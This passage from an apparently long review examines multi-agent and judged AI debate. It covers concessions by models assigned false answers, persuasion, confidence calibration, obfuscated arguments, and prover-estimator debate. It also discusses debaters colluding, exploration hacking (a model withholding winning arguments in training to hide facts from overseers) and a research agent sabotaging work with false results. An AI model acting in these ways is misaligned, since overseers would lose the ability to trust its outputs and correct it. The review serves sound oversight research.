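| MMLU selection, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU selection, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU selection, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

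Revising alone scored higher than debate in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process), mostly because every agent had to read the output of nine others.

Debate and revising alone each more than doubled the 25.6% accuracy of one Qwen agent answering the GSM-Hard problems once, so comparing debate only with single answers would have overstated its benefit. On the MMLU questions, the Qwen groups reached 90.1% consensus by debating and only 81.7% by revising alone, but they were six points more accurate when revising alone.

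Conformity did not cause Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses, but they agreed with each other less than agents revising alone did (42% against 55%). The long prompt seems to have confused them. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 21%.

In Li and colleagues' follow-up, debate's advantage over revising alone depends on how ties are scored. Across twelve settings with multiple-choice questions, debaters were 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than agents that started from the same blind answers and revised alone, when every tie counted as wrong. This scoring penalizes agents revising alone more because they leave more ties. When Li and colleagues instead gave each tie the score that a random choice among the tied answers would earn on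 average, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of debate to 0.4 points against it.

The two studies' results are much closer when scored that way. Reading the output of other copies of the same model adds little to what a model gains from a second look on its own, except that it helps a small group settle on one answer. The larger losses in *The Cost of Consensus* may come from its format. Each agent read nine extracts of its peers' reasoning, each cut to about 140 tokens, with the most confident peer's first. The paper also tested small models, so its results may not hold for stronger ones.

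The freezing experiment's improvement over a blind vote is therefore compatible with the martingale result. The martingale describes only the effect of exchanging answers, whereas agents in a real debate also reconsider the question. When a weak model does this, it has many mistakes to find.

### Giving right answers more influence

If debate falls short because it favors right answers no more than wrong ones, the remedy is to give right answers more weight. Choi and colleagues tested the ideal case by using the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. Without an answer key, they had agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. Because this rule relies on the majority to identify the right answer, it has little to add to a majority vote. Two rounds of debate under the rule averaged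 76%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the 76.9% for a blind vote.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, made two other changes. Before the debate, they drew more blind answers than they needed and kept a set with as many distinct answers as possible, so that the right one was more likely to be among them. This changes the debate's starting answers but not its drift, so the martingale still holds. Their proof that this helps assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed. That is plausible for hard questions, where the right answer might otherwise be missing. On an easy question, selecting for distinct answers can discard useful evidence. If seven of ten blind answers are right and the other three all differ from one another, keeping four distinct answers reduces the right answer's share from 70%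 to 25%.

The other change Zhu and colleagues made does alter the drift. They trained agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer and to take the other agents' scores into account. The training rewarded right answers, high confidence in them, and low confidence in wrong ones. In the weights model, this adds an answer's confidence score to its weight instead of adding 1. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and agents give an average confidence of 8 when right and 5 when wrong. Right answers then supply 4.8 / (4.8 + 2.0), or 71%, of the added weight, and belief drifts toward the truth. If agents are just as confident when wrong, the share falls back to 60% and the drift disappears, and if they are more confident when wrong, belief drifts away from the truth.

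On six question-answering tests, these methods did better than ordinary debate and majority voting. The training also rewarded right answers, so any gain over untrained agents could come partly from better answers rather than better use of confidence. Asking ordinary models for a confidence score is unlikely to have the same effect. In *The Cost of Consensus*, all three models were extremely overconfident, and debate made their stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

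## What signal remains when the debaters must take opposite sides?

In most judged debates, the experimenter assigns each debater an answer to defend, and the prompt often forbids changing sides. The debaters then disagree on every question, easy or hard, so an observer learns nothing from the disagreement. Assigning sides does ensure that someone keeps objecting, whereas *Unanimity Without Persuasion* found that when a free debate reaches a wrong verdict, the dissenters tend to end up agreeing with it. But with assigned sides, any sign of which side is right has to come from something other than agreement, such as a debater conceding, failing to argue its assigned case, losing confidence, or arguing less well than its opponent.

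### Concessions

The best figures on concession come from conversations between a model and a person. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 two-option questions, such as whether a helium balloon moves forwards or backwards when the car it is in accelerates. Participants then discussed five of them with an "advisor" that argued for an assigned answer. The advisor was usually a model, GPT-4.5 in three experiments and GPT-5 in a fourth. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could lie and must never change its assigned answer.

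The models sometimes conceded anyway. They did so in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. The likelihood ratio is

0.080 / (1 / 1,467) ≈ 117

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the answer a debater abandons by conceding has about a 99% probability of being false. By comparison, in the earlier example with four options and 70% accuracy, agreement from a second, independent model had a likelihood ratio of 7.

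However, concessions are rare. Models defending a false answer did not concede 92% of the time, so a model is only about 1.09 times as likely to hold its position when its answer is true as when it is false. Suppose two models debate 1,000 two-option questions, one on each side, and concede at these rates. The debater with the false answer would concede in about 80 debates and the one with the true answer in about one. Someone who chose the opposing answer whenever a debater conceded, and guessed in all the other debates, would be right 54% of the time.

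The ratio of 117 is also imprecise, because it depends on a single conversation in which a model conceded a true answer. If two more models had done so, the ratio would have been 39. The data are compatible with models conceding true answers up to about 0.4% of the time, and at that rate the ratio would be near 20.

One question accounts for 48% of the models' concessions. It asks when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The right answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time, probably because the claim is hard to defend without contradicting the question. Without this question, the concession rate for false answers falls to between 4% and 5%, and the ratio falls to roughly 60. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions. Concessions may therefore be most common on questions where the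 false answer is easiest to expose and a judge needs the least help.

The opponents in these conversations were people, and models defending a false answer conceded more often to those who had disagreed with it at the start (11.0% of the time) than to those who had agreed (2.6%). A model opponent might win more concessions by pressing harder, or fewer by arguing badly for the truth. But the opponent's arguments did not cause every concession. About a fifth came in the model's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected someone who already accepted the false answer.

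The signal may also disappear in newer models. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations. Jones and colleagues had by then removed the questions with the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of the time when defending a false answer on the remaining questions. At that rate, GPT-5 would have conceded about ten times. When defending a false answer, GPT-5 made false statements in 96% of conversations, about as often as GPT-4.5 (97%), and misleading statements in 84%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may follow instructions more closely. Training debaters to win could also suppress concessions, since a debater that concedes usually loses.

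A model can also fail to argue its assigned case without openly giving it up. Models failed to argue their case in 5.4% of conversations about false answers and 1.5% of those about true ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.6. Only 30% of these failures were also counted as concessions, so looking only for an explicit change of side would miss most of them.

### What a concession reveals

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer these questions correctly when they weren't assigned a side. A model assigned a false answer was therefore usually arguing against the answer it would have given on its own. Its concessions may show what it believes, but they favor the correct answer only if that belief is correct.

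A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model concedes 8.0% of the time when it argues against its own belief and 0.07% of the time when it argues for it, whether or not the belief is true. On two-option questions, the value of a concession then depends on how often the model's beliefs are right:

| Model's beliefs that are right | Concedes a false answer | Concedes a true answer | Likelihood ratio |
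|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 8.0% | 0.07% | 117 |
| 90% | 7.2% | 0.86% | 8.4 |
| 70% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1 |

At 70% accuracy, the ratio is almost the same as the 7:3 odds that the model's blind answer is right. Such a concession gives an observer about as much information as asking the model for its own answer before the debate, which takes less compute and works on every question. The concession adds information only if the opponent's argument showed the model a mistake it had not noticed.

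### Arguing for and against a belief

A model that won't concede may still argue less persuasively for a side it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as debaters. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. To find each model's belief, they asked it every question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its position, which left 145.

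Every pair of models debated these questions from both sides, for three turns each, and neither model was allowed to concede. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs.

The advantage of arguing for a believed position varied between models. In debates where the models spoke in turn, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost the same rating when arguing for what they believed, but Claude's overall rating was about 100 points lower than o3's because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. For o3 and Gemini, the difference between arguing for and against their beliefs was fairly small.

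The judge's own opinions could explain much of this result. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also have a conventional answer. If the debaters and the judge share the conventional view, a model arguing for its own belief is also arguing for the judge's, and may win without being more persuasive.

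GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief on a question, and tended to prefer the arguments against the belief for their relevance, clarity and evidence. A judge who expected the insincere side to write worse arguments would have been misled. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings, so a side may look weaker only because it spoke first.

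None of these questions had a correct answer, so Carro and colleagues could not test whether the more persuasive side was right. Jones and colleagues could, because they also recruited people as advisors and knew how each had first answered the question. In the last conversation of each session, the participant always started out disagreeing with the advisor's assigned answer. The human advisors won the participant over at these rates:

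| Advisor's task | Assigned answer was true | Assigned answer was false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Argue for their own first answer | 56% | 43% |
| Argue against their own first answer | 74% | 26% |

People were most persuasive when arguing for the correct answer to a question they had got wrong. Overall, they were about as persuasive when arguing for their own answer as when arguing against it (50% and 48%), so their advantage came from the answer being true. But each percentage comes from only about 30 conversations, and the study cannot separate truth from belief in the same way for models, because they could already answer the questions correctly.

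Arguing for the truth gave model advisors a smaller advantage. When the participant disagreed and the model's track record didn't indicate whether it was right, models persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 71% of the time. Failing to persuade someone was therefore weak evidence that the model's answer was false, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The advantage was about 17 percentage points among people who started 90% confident but only about 1 point among those who started 50% confident, so a judge with no firm opinion would learn very little from finding a model persuasive.

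### Letting debaters choose a side

If models argue better for what they believe, a debate could let them choose sides instead of assigning them. Their choices could then reveal which answer each model believes is right. Carro and colleagues tried this by asking each model to choose a side to defend. The models rarely chose against their earlier beliefs when the prompt described no particular judge, but they did so much more often when it described a judge who would probably disagree with those beliefs.

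The prompt also told the models to convince the judge, so switching was a reasonable way to do that. Two models that choose the same side may therefore have chosen the one they expected the judge to favor, rather than the side they believed was correct. A model's choice of side is better evidence of its belief when it knows nothing about the judge's views, and better still when it answers before learning that there will be a debate.

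### Confidence on both sides

A debater's confidence could also show that its side is weak. Only one side can win, so two well-calibrated debaters who have read the same transcript should give chances of winning that add up to about 100%. In practice, models tend to expect to win whichever side they argue. In private bets made before seeing any of their opponent's arguments, models put their chances at about 73% on average, when 50% would have been reasonable. Their confidence then rose during the debate. If both debaters become more confident, at least one is moving in the wrong direction, and neither increase is a reason to believe that side.

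Part of the explanation may be that models favor their own words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in an identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced this overconfidence. A debate transcript includes each model's own case, so the same effect could occur there.

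The difference between two debaters' confidence may still be informative when the level is not. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, studied this in group debates between two models, which were free to change their answers. Each answer came with a confidence score from 0 to 100, taken either from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer or from the model's own statement. The researchers then corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits the formula

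P(right) = σ(As + B)

to a separate set of questions with known answers. Here s is the raw score, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and A and B are the fitted constants.

For GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on MMLU, they counted how often the model with the right answer was more confident than the model with the wrong one, leaving out ties:

| Score based on word probabilities | Blind answers | Still disagreeing after one round |
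|---|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 60.8% (129 of 212) | 27.3% (27 of 99) |
| Corrected | 66.8% (263 of 394) | 57.5% (100 of 174) |

When confidence scores were corrected against known answers, greater confidence in a blind answer had a likelihood ratio of about 2, which fell to about 1.4 after a round of debate. With uncorrected scores, the more confident model was wrong in nearly three-quarters of the remaining disagreements. The pattern varied by test and by pair of models, and confidence sometimes became more informative after debate. Still, these figures suggest recording confidence before the debate and correcting it before comparing two models.

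### What forced opposition costs

Instructing a model to disagree can also make its answers worse. Lin and Hooi compared several forms of debate, including the 2023 design by Liang and colleagues in which a negative debater must oppose the affirmative one. They observed that the negative debater gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise have answered correctly. The table gives accuracy for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. BIGGSM is a set of difficult calculation problems, BBH a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and MATH a set of competition problems for secondary-school students.

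| Test | GPT-4o-mini alone | Phi-4 alone | Ordinary debate | Forced opposition | Debate with corrected confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIGGSM | 62.8% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| BBH | 71.8% | 70.9% | 73.8% | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| MMLU | 76.3% | 78.2% | 80.5% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| MATH | 60.0% | 73.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 78.4% |

Forced opposition did worse than ordinary debate on all four tests, and on BIGGSM it did worse than either model alone. A debater that follows instructions to disagree has to be wrong whenever the affirmative debater is right. GPT-4o-mini, which took the affirmative side, solved about 63% of the BIGGSM problems when working alone. If it did equally well in the debate, Phi-4 could be right on at most about 37% while following those instructions, although it solved 76% by itself.

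GPT-4o-mini also served as the moderator that chose the final answer, which may explain some of the loss. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Phi-4, forced opposition again did worse on three tests but better on MATH (71.7% against 69.3%). An objection that a model was instructed to make is no evidence that it has found a mistake, and the same is true when a model plays devil's advocate against a unanimous answer.

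By contrast, showing the debaters each other's confidence raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini and Llama reached consensus on MMLU by around 11%. Both models also became more accurate, so the extra agreement cannot have been mostly on wrong answers. Llama scored 82.0% alone, 76.7% after an ordinary debate, and 83.4% after a debate with corrected confidence scores. Most of its gain over ordinary debate therefore came from recovering accuracy that ordinary debate had lost.

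### When convergence from opposite sides is worth more

When debaters start on opposite sides, one of them has to give way before they can agree. Their agreement therefore seems more impressive than agreement from the start, but whether it deserves more trust depends on how often the debater defending the wrong answer is the one who gives way.

Suppose two models disagree on a true-or-false question and are equally likely to be right. If the wrong one is r times as likely to give way as the right one, the answer they end up sharing is right with odds of r to 1. This can be compared with the odds that a shared blind answer is right. For two models that are each right 70% of the time, those odds depend on how much their errors overlap:

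| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Odds that a shared blind answer is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 5.4 to 1 |
| 0.47 (typical of different developers' models) | 58.9% | 18.9% | 3.1 to 1 |
| Close to 1 (nearly identical models) | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |

Convergence from opposite sides is stronger evidence that an answer is correct than initial agreement only if r is larger than the number in the last column. This condition is easiest to meet when the initial agreement is between near copies of the same model, because that agreement adds almost no evidence beyond one model's answer.

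Ordinary debate often falls short of even the lowest of these numbers. In Kota's study of prediction markets, when models initially disagreed on a question but came to agree, their answer was right only about half the time, as if r were close to 1. Lin and Hooi found that when only one of two models started with the right answer, fewer than half of ordinary debates on BBH and MMLU converged on it. The concessions GPT-4.5 made against its instructions had a far higher ratio, but it already knew the answers to those questions.

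A concession deserves the most weight when a model has an instruction or incentive to defend an answer it had also chosen blind, but gives it up because its opponent points out an error that someone else can check. The blind choice matters because a model that never believed its assigned answer may only be revealing its earlier belief when it concedes. Vamosi and Forkert give an example that partly fits. DeepSeek-R1 had reached its own conclusion about a question of cause and effect, and Qwen3 persuaded it to change to the correct answer, "no". But neither model had been told to hold its ground, and the pair nearly always ended up agreeing, so a change of mind was not a demanding test.

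It would help to know beforehand how easily a model changes its answer under pressure. Li and colleagues measured this by asking each question again with arguments of four strengths and two kinds of social cue, and counting how often the answer changed. But models that revise their answers equally often can still differ in how often they lose a correct majority, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B did, so a total count is not enough. To estimate r, a researcher has to use questions with known answers and count separately how often a model abandons right answers and wrong ones.

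## Does debate as an oversight method depend on the debaters agreeing?

Judged debate does not depend on the debaters agreeing, and they may disagree to the end. In theory, its answer can be trusted because a judge upheld it after an opponent had the chance and an incentive to attack it. If the debaters agree from the start, the judge may have nothing to examine.

### The 2018 game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both agents commit to an answer before they argue, and an agent is rewarded only if the judge picks it as the winner. Stating the answers first makes lying harder. In a small test on handwritten digits, two debaters saw the whole image and revealed six pixels of it to the judge, an image classifier. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could win by leading the judge to any wrong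 digit.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, each agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a falsehood. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the subject and the judge.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a weak judge can settle a large question. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge can only add small numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges it. Alice then has to split that half the same way.

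| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her counts for the two halves | True counts |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had said six and split the total truthfully, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The debate also stays short as the range grows, since 30 splits are enough for a count of the primes up to about a billion.

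The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, so it takes at most a fixed power of the question's length in steps. They proved that if both debaters play optimally and make a polynomial number of statements, debate before such a judge can solve any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all such problems.

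The theorem is about the judge's verdict, and it requires the debaters to play optimally but not to agree. Alice and Bob could still disagree about 15 when the judge rules. Optimal play does matter, because if Bob had challenged Alice's count for 1–8, which was correct, he would have lost and her false total would have stood.

### When both debaters give the same answer

The 2018 rules allow both agents to give the same answer and argue for it. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage because neither agent has to defend a false answer. If training works as they hope, both agents will tell the truth, so they will usually agree on questions with one right answer.

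However, agents may agree on a false answer because they share a mistake or because both have learned to give an answer that judges like. In the holiday example, suppose Alice and Bob both answer Bali and neither mentions the passport. One of them still has to win, but each can try to win by praising the beaches, and neither gains by attacking an answer it has also given. The judge hears a case for Bali and no case against it, much as in consultancy.

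Debaters do need to agree on some smaller points. A judge can't read all of a proof thousands of pages long, so the judge accepts whatever neither side disputes and examines the one step in dispute. A judge who has never heard of a functor may still see that a conclusion follows from three premises both debaters accept. Relying on undisputed premises is reasonable only if the opponent would have objected to a false one.

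The same condition applies when people use the trained models. In the 2018 proposal, the agents can skip the debate after training and answer directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes still running the debate, but without a human judge, and trusting one model's answer unless its opponent points out a flaw. Suppose the opponent objects to 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. It is then 9.5 times (0.95 / 0.10) as likely to stay silent when the answer is right as when it is wrong. If it objects to only 10% of wrong answers, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and its silence is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

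Irving and colleagues want the judge's opinion to settle by the end of a debate. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at that point, they consider the method to have failed. Researchers can test for this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, though a judge can settle on the wrong answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem that can arise without it. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

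Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor. RSA encryption is secure only if finding one is infeasible.

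Barnes and Christiano considered this case fairly easy to recognize, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They worried more about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports its answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

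Debaters can agree about every step of a long argument and still disagree about its conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Both can say that any step is 99.9% likely to be right, although the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false. Checking ten steps at random would find the error only 1% of the time.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent can name a step it considers wrong, and only that step goes to human judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In their example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find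 a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent challenges the estimate, human raters examine the study, and the model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

Debate needs no more human judgement for a long argument than for a short one, provided that small errors in people's judgements cannot add up to a large change in the result. But a complete argument that people could check has to exist and be short enough to write out. There may be no such argument for a conclusion that an expert reaches by intuition built up over thousands of cases.

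In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debaters examine only part of the argument. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to break down further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. A human judges the last step.

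Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. In ordinary debate, Bob could lose because he couldn't find the flaw. Here Alice gains nothing by hiding it, and Bob's estimates imply that her conclusion is false.

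This protection makes some true claims harder to defend, because Bob can also cast doubt on many true subclaims at once. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a sixth of all the studies, picked at random from the favorable ones, would remove the majority. Each favorable study then has a one-in-four chance of being overturned, so ρ = 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because overturning one random step is enough to break it.

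An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the breakdown. With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so training may do little to reinforce honest arguments with many essential steps. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

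In this protocol, Alice gets a small reward for agreeing with Bob, which means that her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's initial probability. If Bob's probabilities are good enough that Alice can't find errors in them, she matches his estimate about as often as she gives the right answer. Their agreement is informative because Alice would also have been rewarded for showing that Bob was wrong.

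### Judges who are systematically wrong

Debate protocols can only be as reliable as the human judgements they use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate treat those judgements as defining what is correct. If most people would misjudge the last step, the debater who exploits their mistake wins even when both debaters play optimally.

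People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, and avoiding questions they cannot judge well. Taking a majority vote helps only if the judges don't all share the bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that AI judges may also be less likely than people to revise their beliefs.

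### Debaters that collude

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that simple debate assumes both debaters will faithfully act as opponents. The zero-sum reward encourages this, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but worried that the agents would then tell lies consistent with each other. A reward for agreement alone would carry the same risk.

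A zero-sum reward doesn't restrain a debater that cares about something other than winning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, discuss *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain winning arguments during training so that training cannot reinforce them. It might do this to hide a fact from its overseers. Two copies of the same model could both withhold that fact without communicating, and the judge would see an ordinary debate.

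One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train the other further against it. If the fixed debater's reward falls, its opponent has found arguments that training had missed. If the reward stays the same, that is some evidence that the opponent wasn't withholding arguments, but it could have withheld them in the extra training too. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably. They also warn that a model trained to imitate human judges might collude with the debaters.

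### Debaters that know the same things

Honest debaters can also miss the same mistake. If neither Alice nor Bob knows how long it takes to get a passport, neither can object that one won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Irving and colleagues recommended using the same model for both sides so that they would be equally strong, but this also gives them the same gaps in knowledge.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, models how much different knowledge is worth. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, and η the value of the relevant knowledge that only the other model has. The most that debate can add is

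√(K² + η²) − K

If K is 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a private contribution of 0.1 raises the best possible score by less than 0.01, while a contribution of 0.6 raises it by 0.2. If both models know the same things, η is zero and debate can achieve no more than one model could by criticizing its own answers.

However, Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. The main purpose of judged debate is to expose lies, and such a judge doesn't need debaters for that. In the example with primes, Bob helps a judge who cannot count them all, even if he and Alice know exactly the same numbers. Young's result therefore concerns the best answer two models can find together. It doesn't show that debate between copies is useless for checking answers.

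Competition deters collusion, but Young also shows that too strong an incentive to win can stop models from combining what they know. Suppose they score 0.9 if both share their private knowledge, 0.6 if both hold it back, and 0.3 if only one shares. Each also gets a bonus for arguing competitively instead of sharing. Once the bonus exceeds 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the model that moves first holds back, the other does the same, and they score 0.6 instead of 0.9.

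### Leaving a debate undecided

A judge who must always choose a winner will sometimes have to guess. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a proposal in which a debate can end undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing case. This is meant to limit the harm from obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in such an argument no longer has to lose. A debate could also end undecided when both debaters give the same answer but neither provides an argument the judge can check.

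In the stricter protocol of *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person checks parts of a model's argument and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. If the person runs out of time first, they reject the claim. Requiring more checks makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

Irving and colleagues would let the agents themselves admit ignorance if they can justify doing so. Without that requirement, an agent could claim ignorance on every question and debate would be useless. In the holiday example, Alice could justify admitting ignorance by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. People could easily notice if agents claimed ignorance too often, but they might miss a case where an agent should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to point this out.

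### What a developer would have to defend

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and would have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What could make it false |
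|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to optimally. | They avoid some winning arguments, or training settles on a poor strategy. |
| Debaters that play this well rarely give wrong answers. | They win with obfuscated arguments, or the judges are systematically wrong. |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use. | The agent meets new kinds of tasks and continued training doesn't keep up. |
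| The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. | The agent makes a few coordinated errors where they do the most damage. |

None of these claims requires the debaters to agree. The second compares debate with a much larger process in which judges would examine every possible argument and counterargument. Even that process could reach a false conclusion, for example if a debater used the same word in different senses in different branches of the argument. Cross-examination, or questioning separate copies of a debater, can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

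The sketch does use agreement between verdicts as a final check. The developer would hold several debates about each research paper the agent produced and use the paper only if it passed them all. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five of five debates only 0.03% of the time. But a false paper that exploited a bias shared by every judge could pass all five as easily as one.

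Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Experiments such as those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) are somewhat encouraging about training, but they don't establish that debaters reach near-optimal play.

### Whether debaters can learn to win honestly

Training may never find an honest winning strategy, even if one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory mostly skipped this problem by assuming that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts over a series of questions. For each question, one debater proposes an answer, both argue, and the judge rules, but nobody tells the debaters the correct answer.

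Lechner and colleagues found cases in which opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters make only a limited number of mistakes. One of the cooperating debaters still raises objections, but to help both learn what is true. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea with real models, asking them to reach consensus or identify exactly where they disagree. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

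These results show that cooperation can help models that are trying to find the truth, but not that an overseer can trust models to cooperate honestly. The mathematical model assumes that the cooperating debaters share the goal of avoiding mistakes, whereas the opposed debaters in Irving and colleagues' game are supposed to need only the desire to win.

Lechner and colleagues also studied judges that are sometimes wrong. They constructed problems in which debaters can limit themselves to d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown an answer after each attempt, if k of those answers are wrong, the learner makes only about k more mistakes in the long run. Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training. This is compatible with Lechner and colleagues'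 result, because the wrong verdicts in their problems can fall wherever they do the most harm.

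## Do debates help a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones?

Debate sometimes helps, and it helps most when a debater supplies something the judge would otherwise have missed, such as a quotation or a counterexample, and the judge can check it. When the judge can already see everything the debaters see, results range from large gains to losses. Some of the gains look larger than they are because the researchers compared debate with a weak alternative.

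### Early experiments with a hidden text

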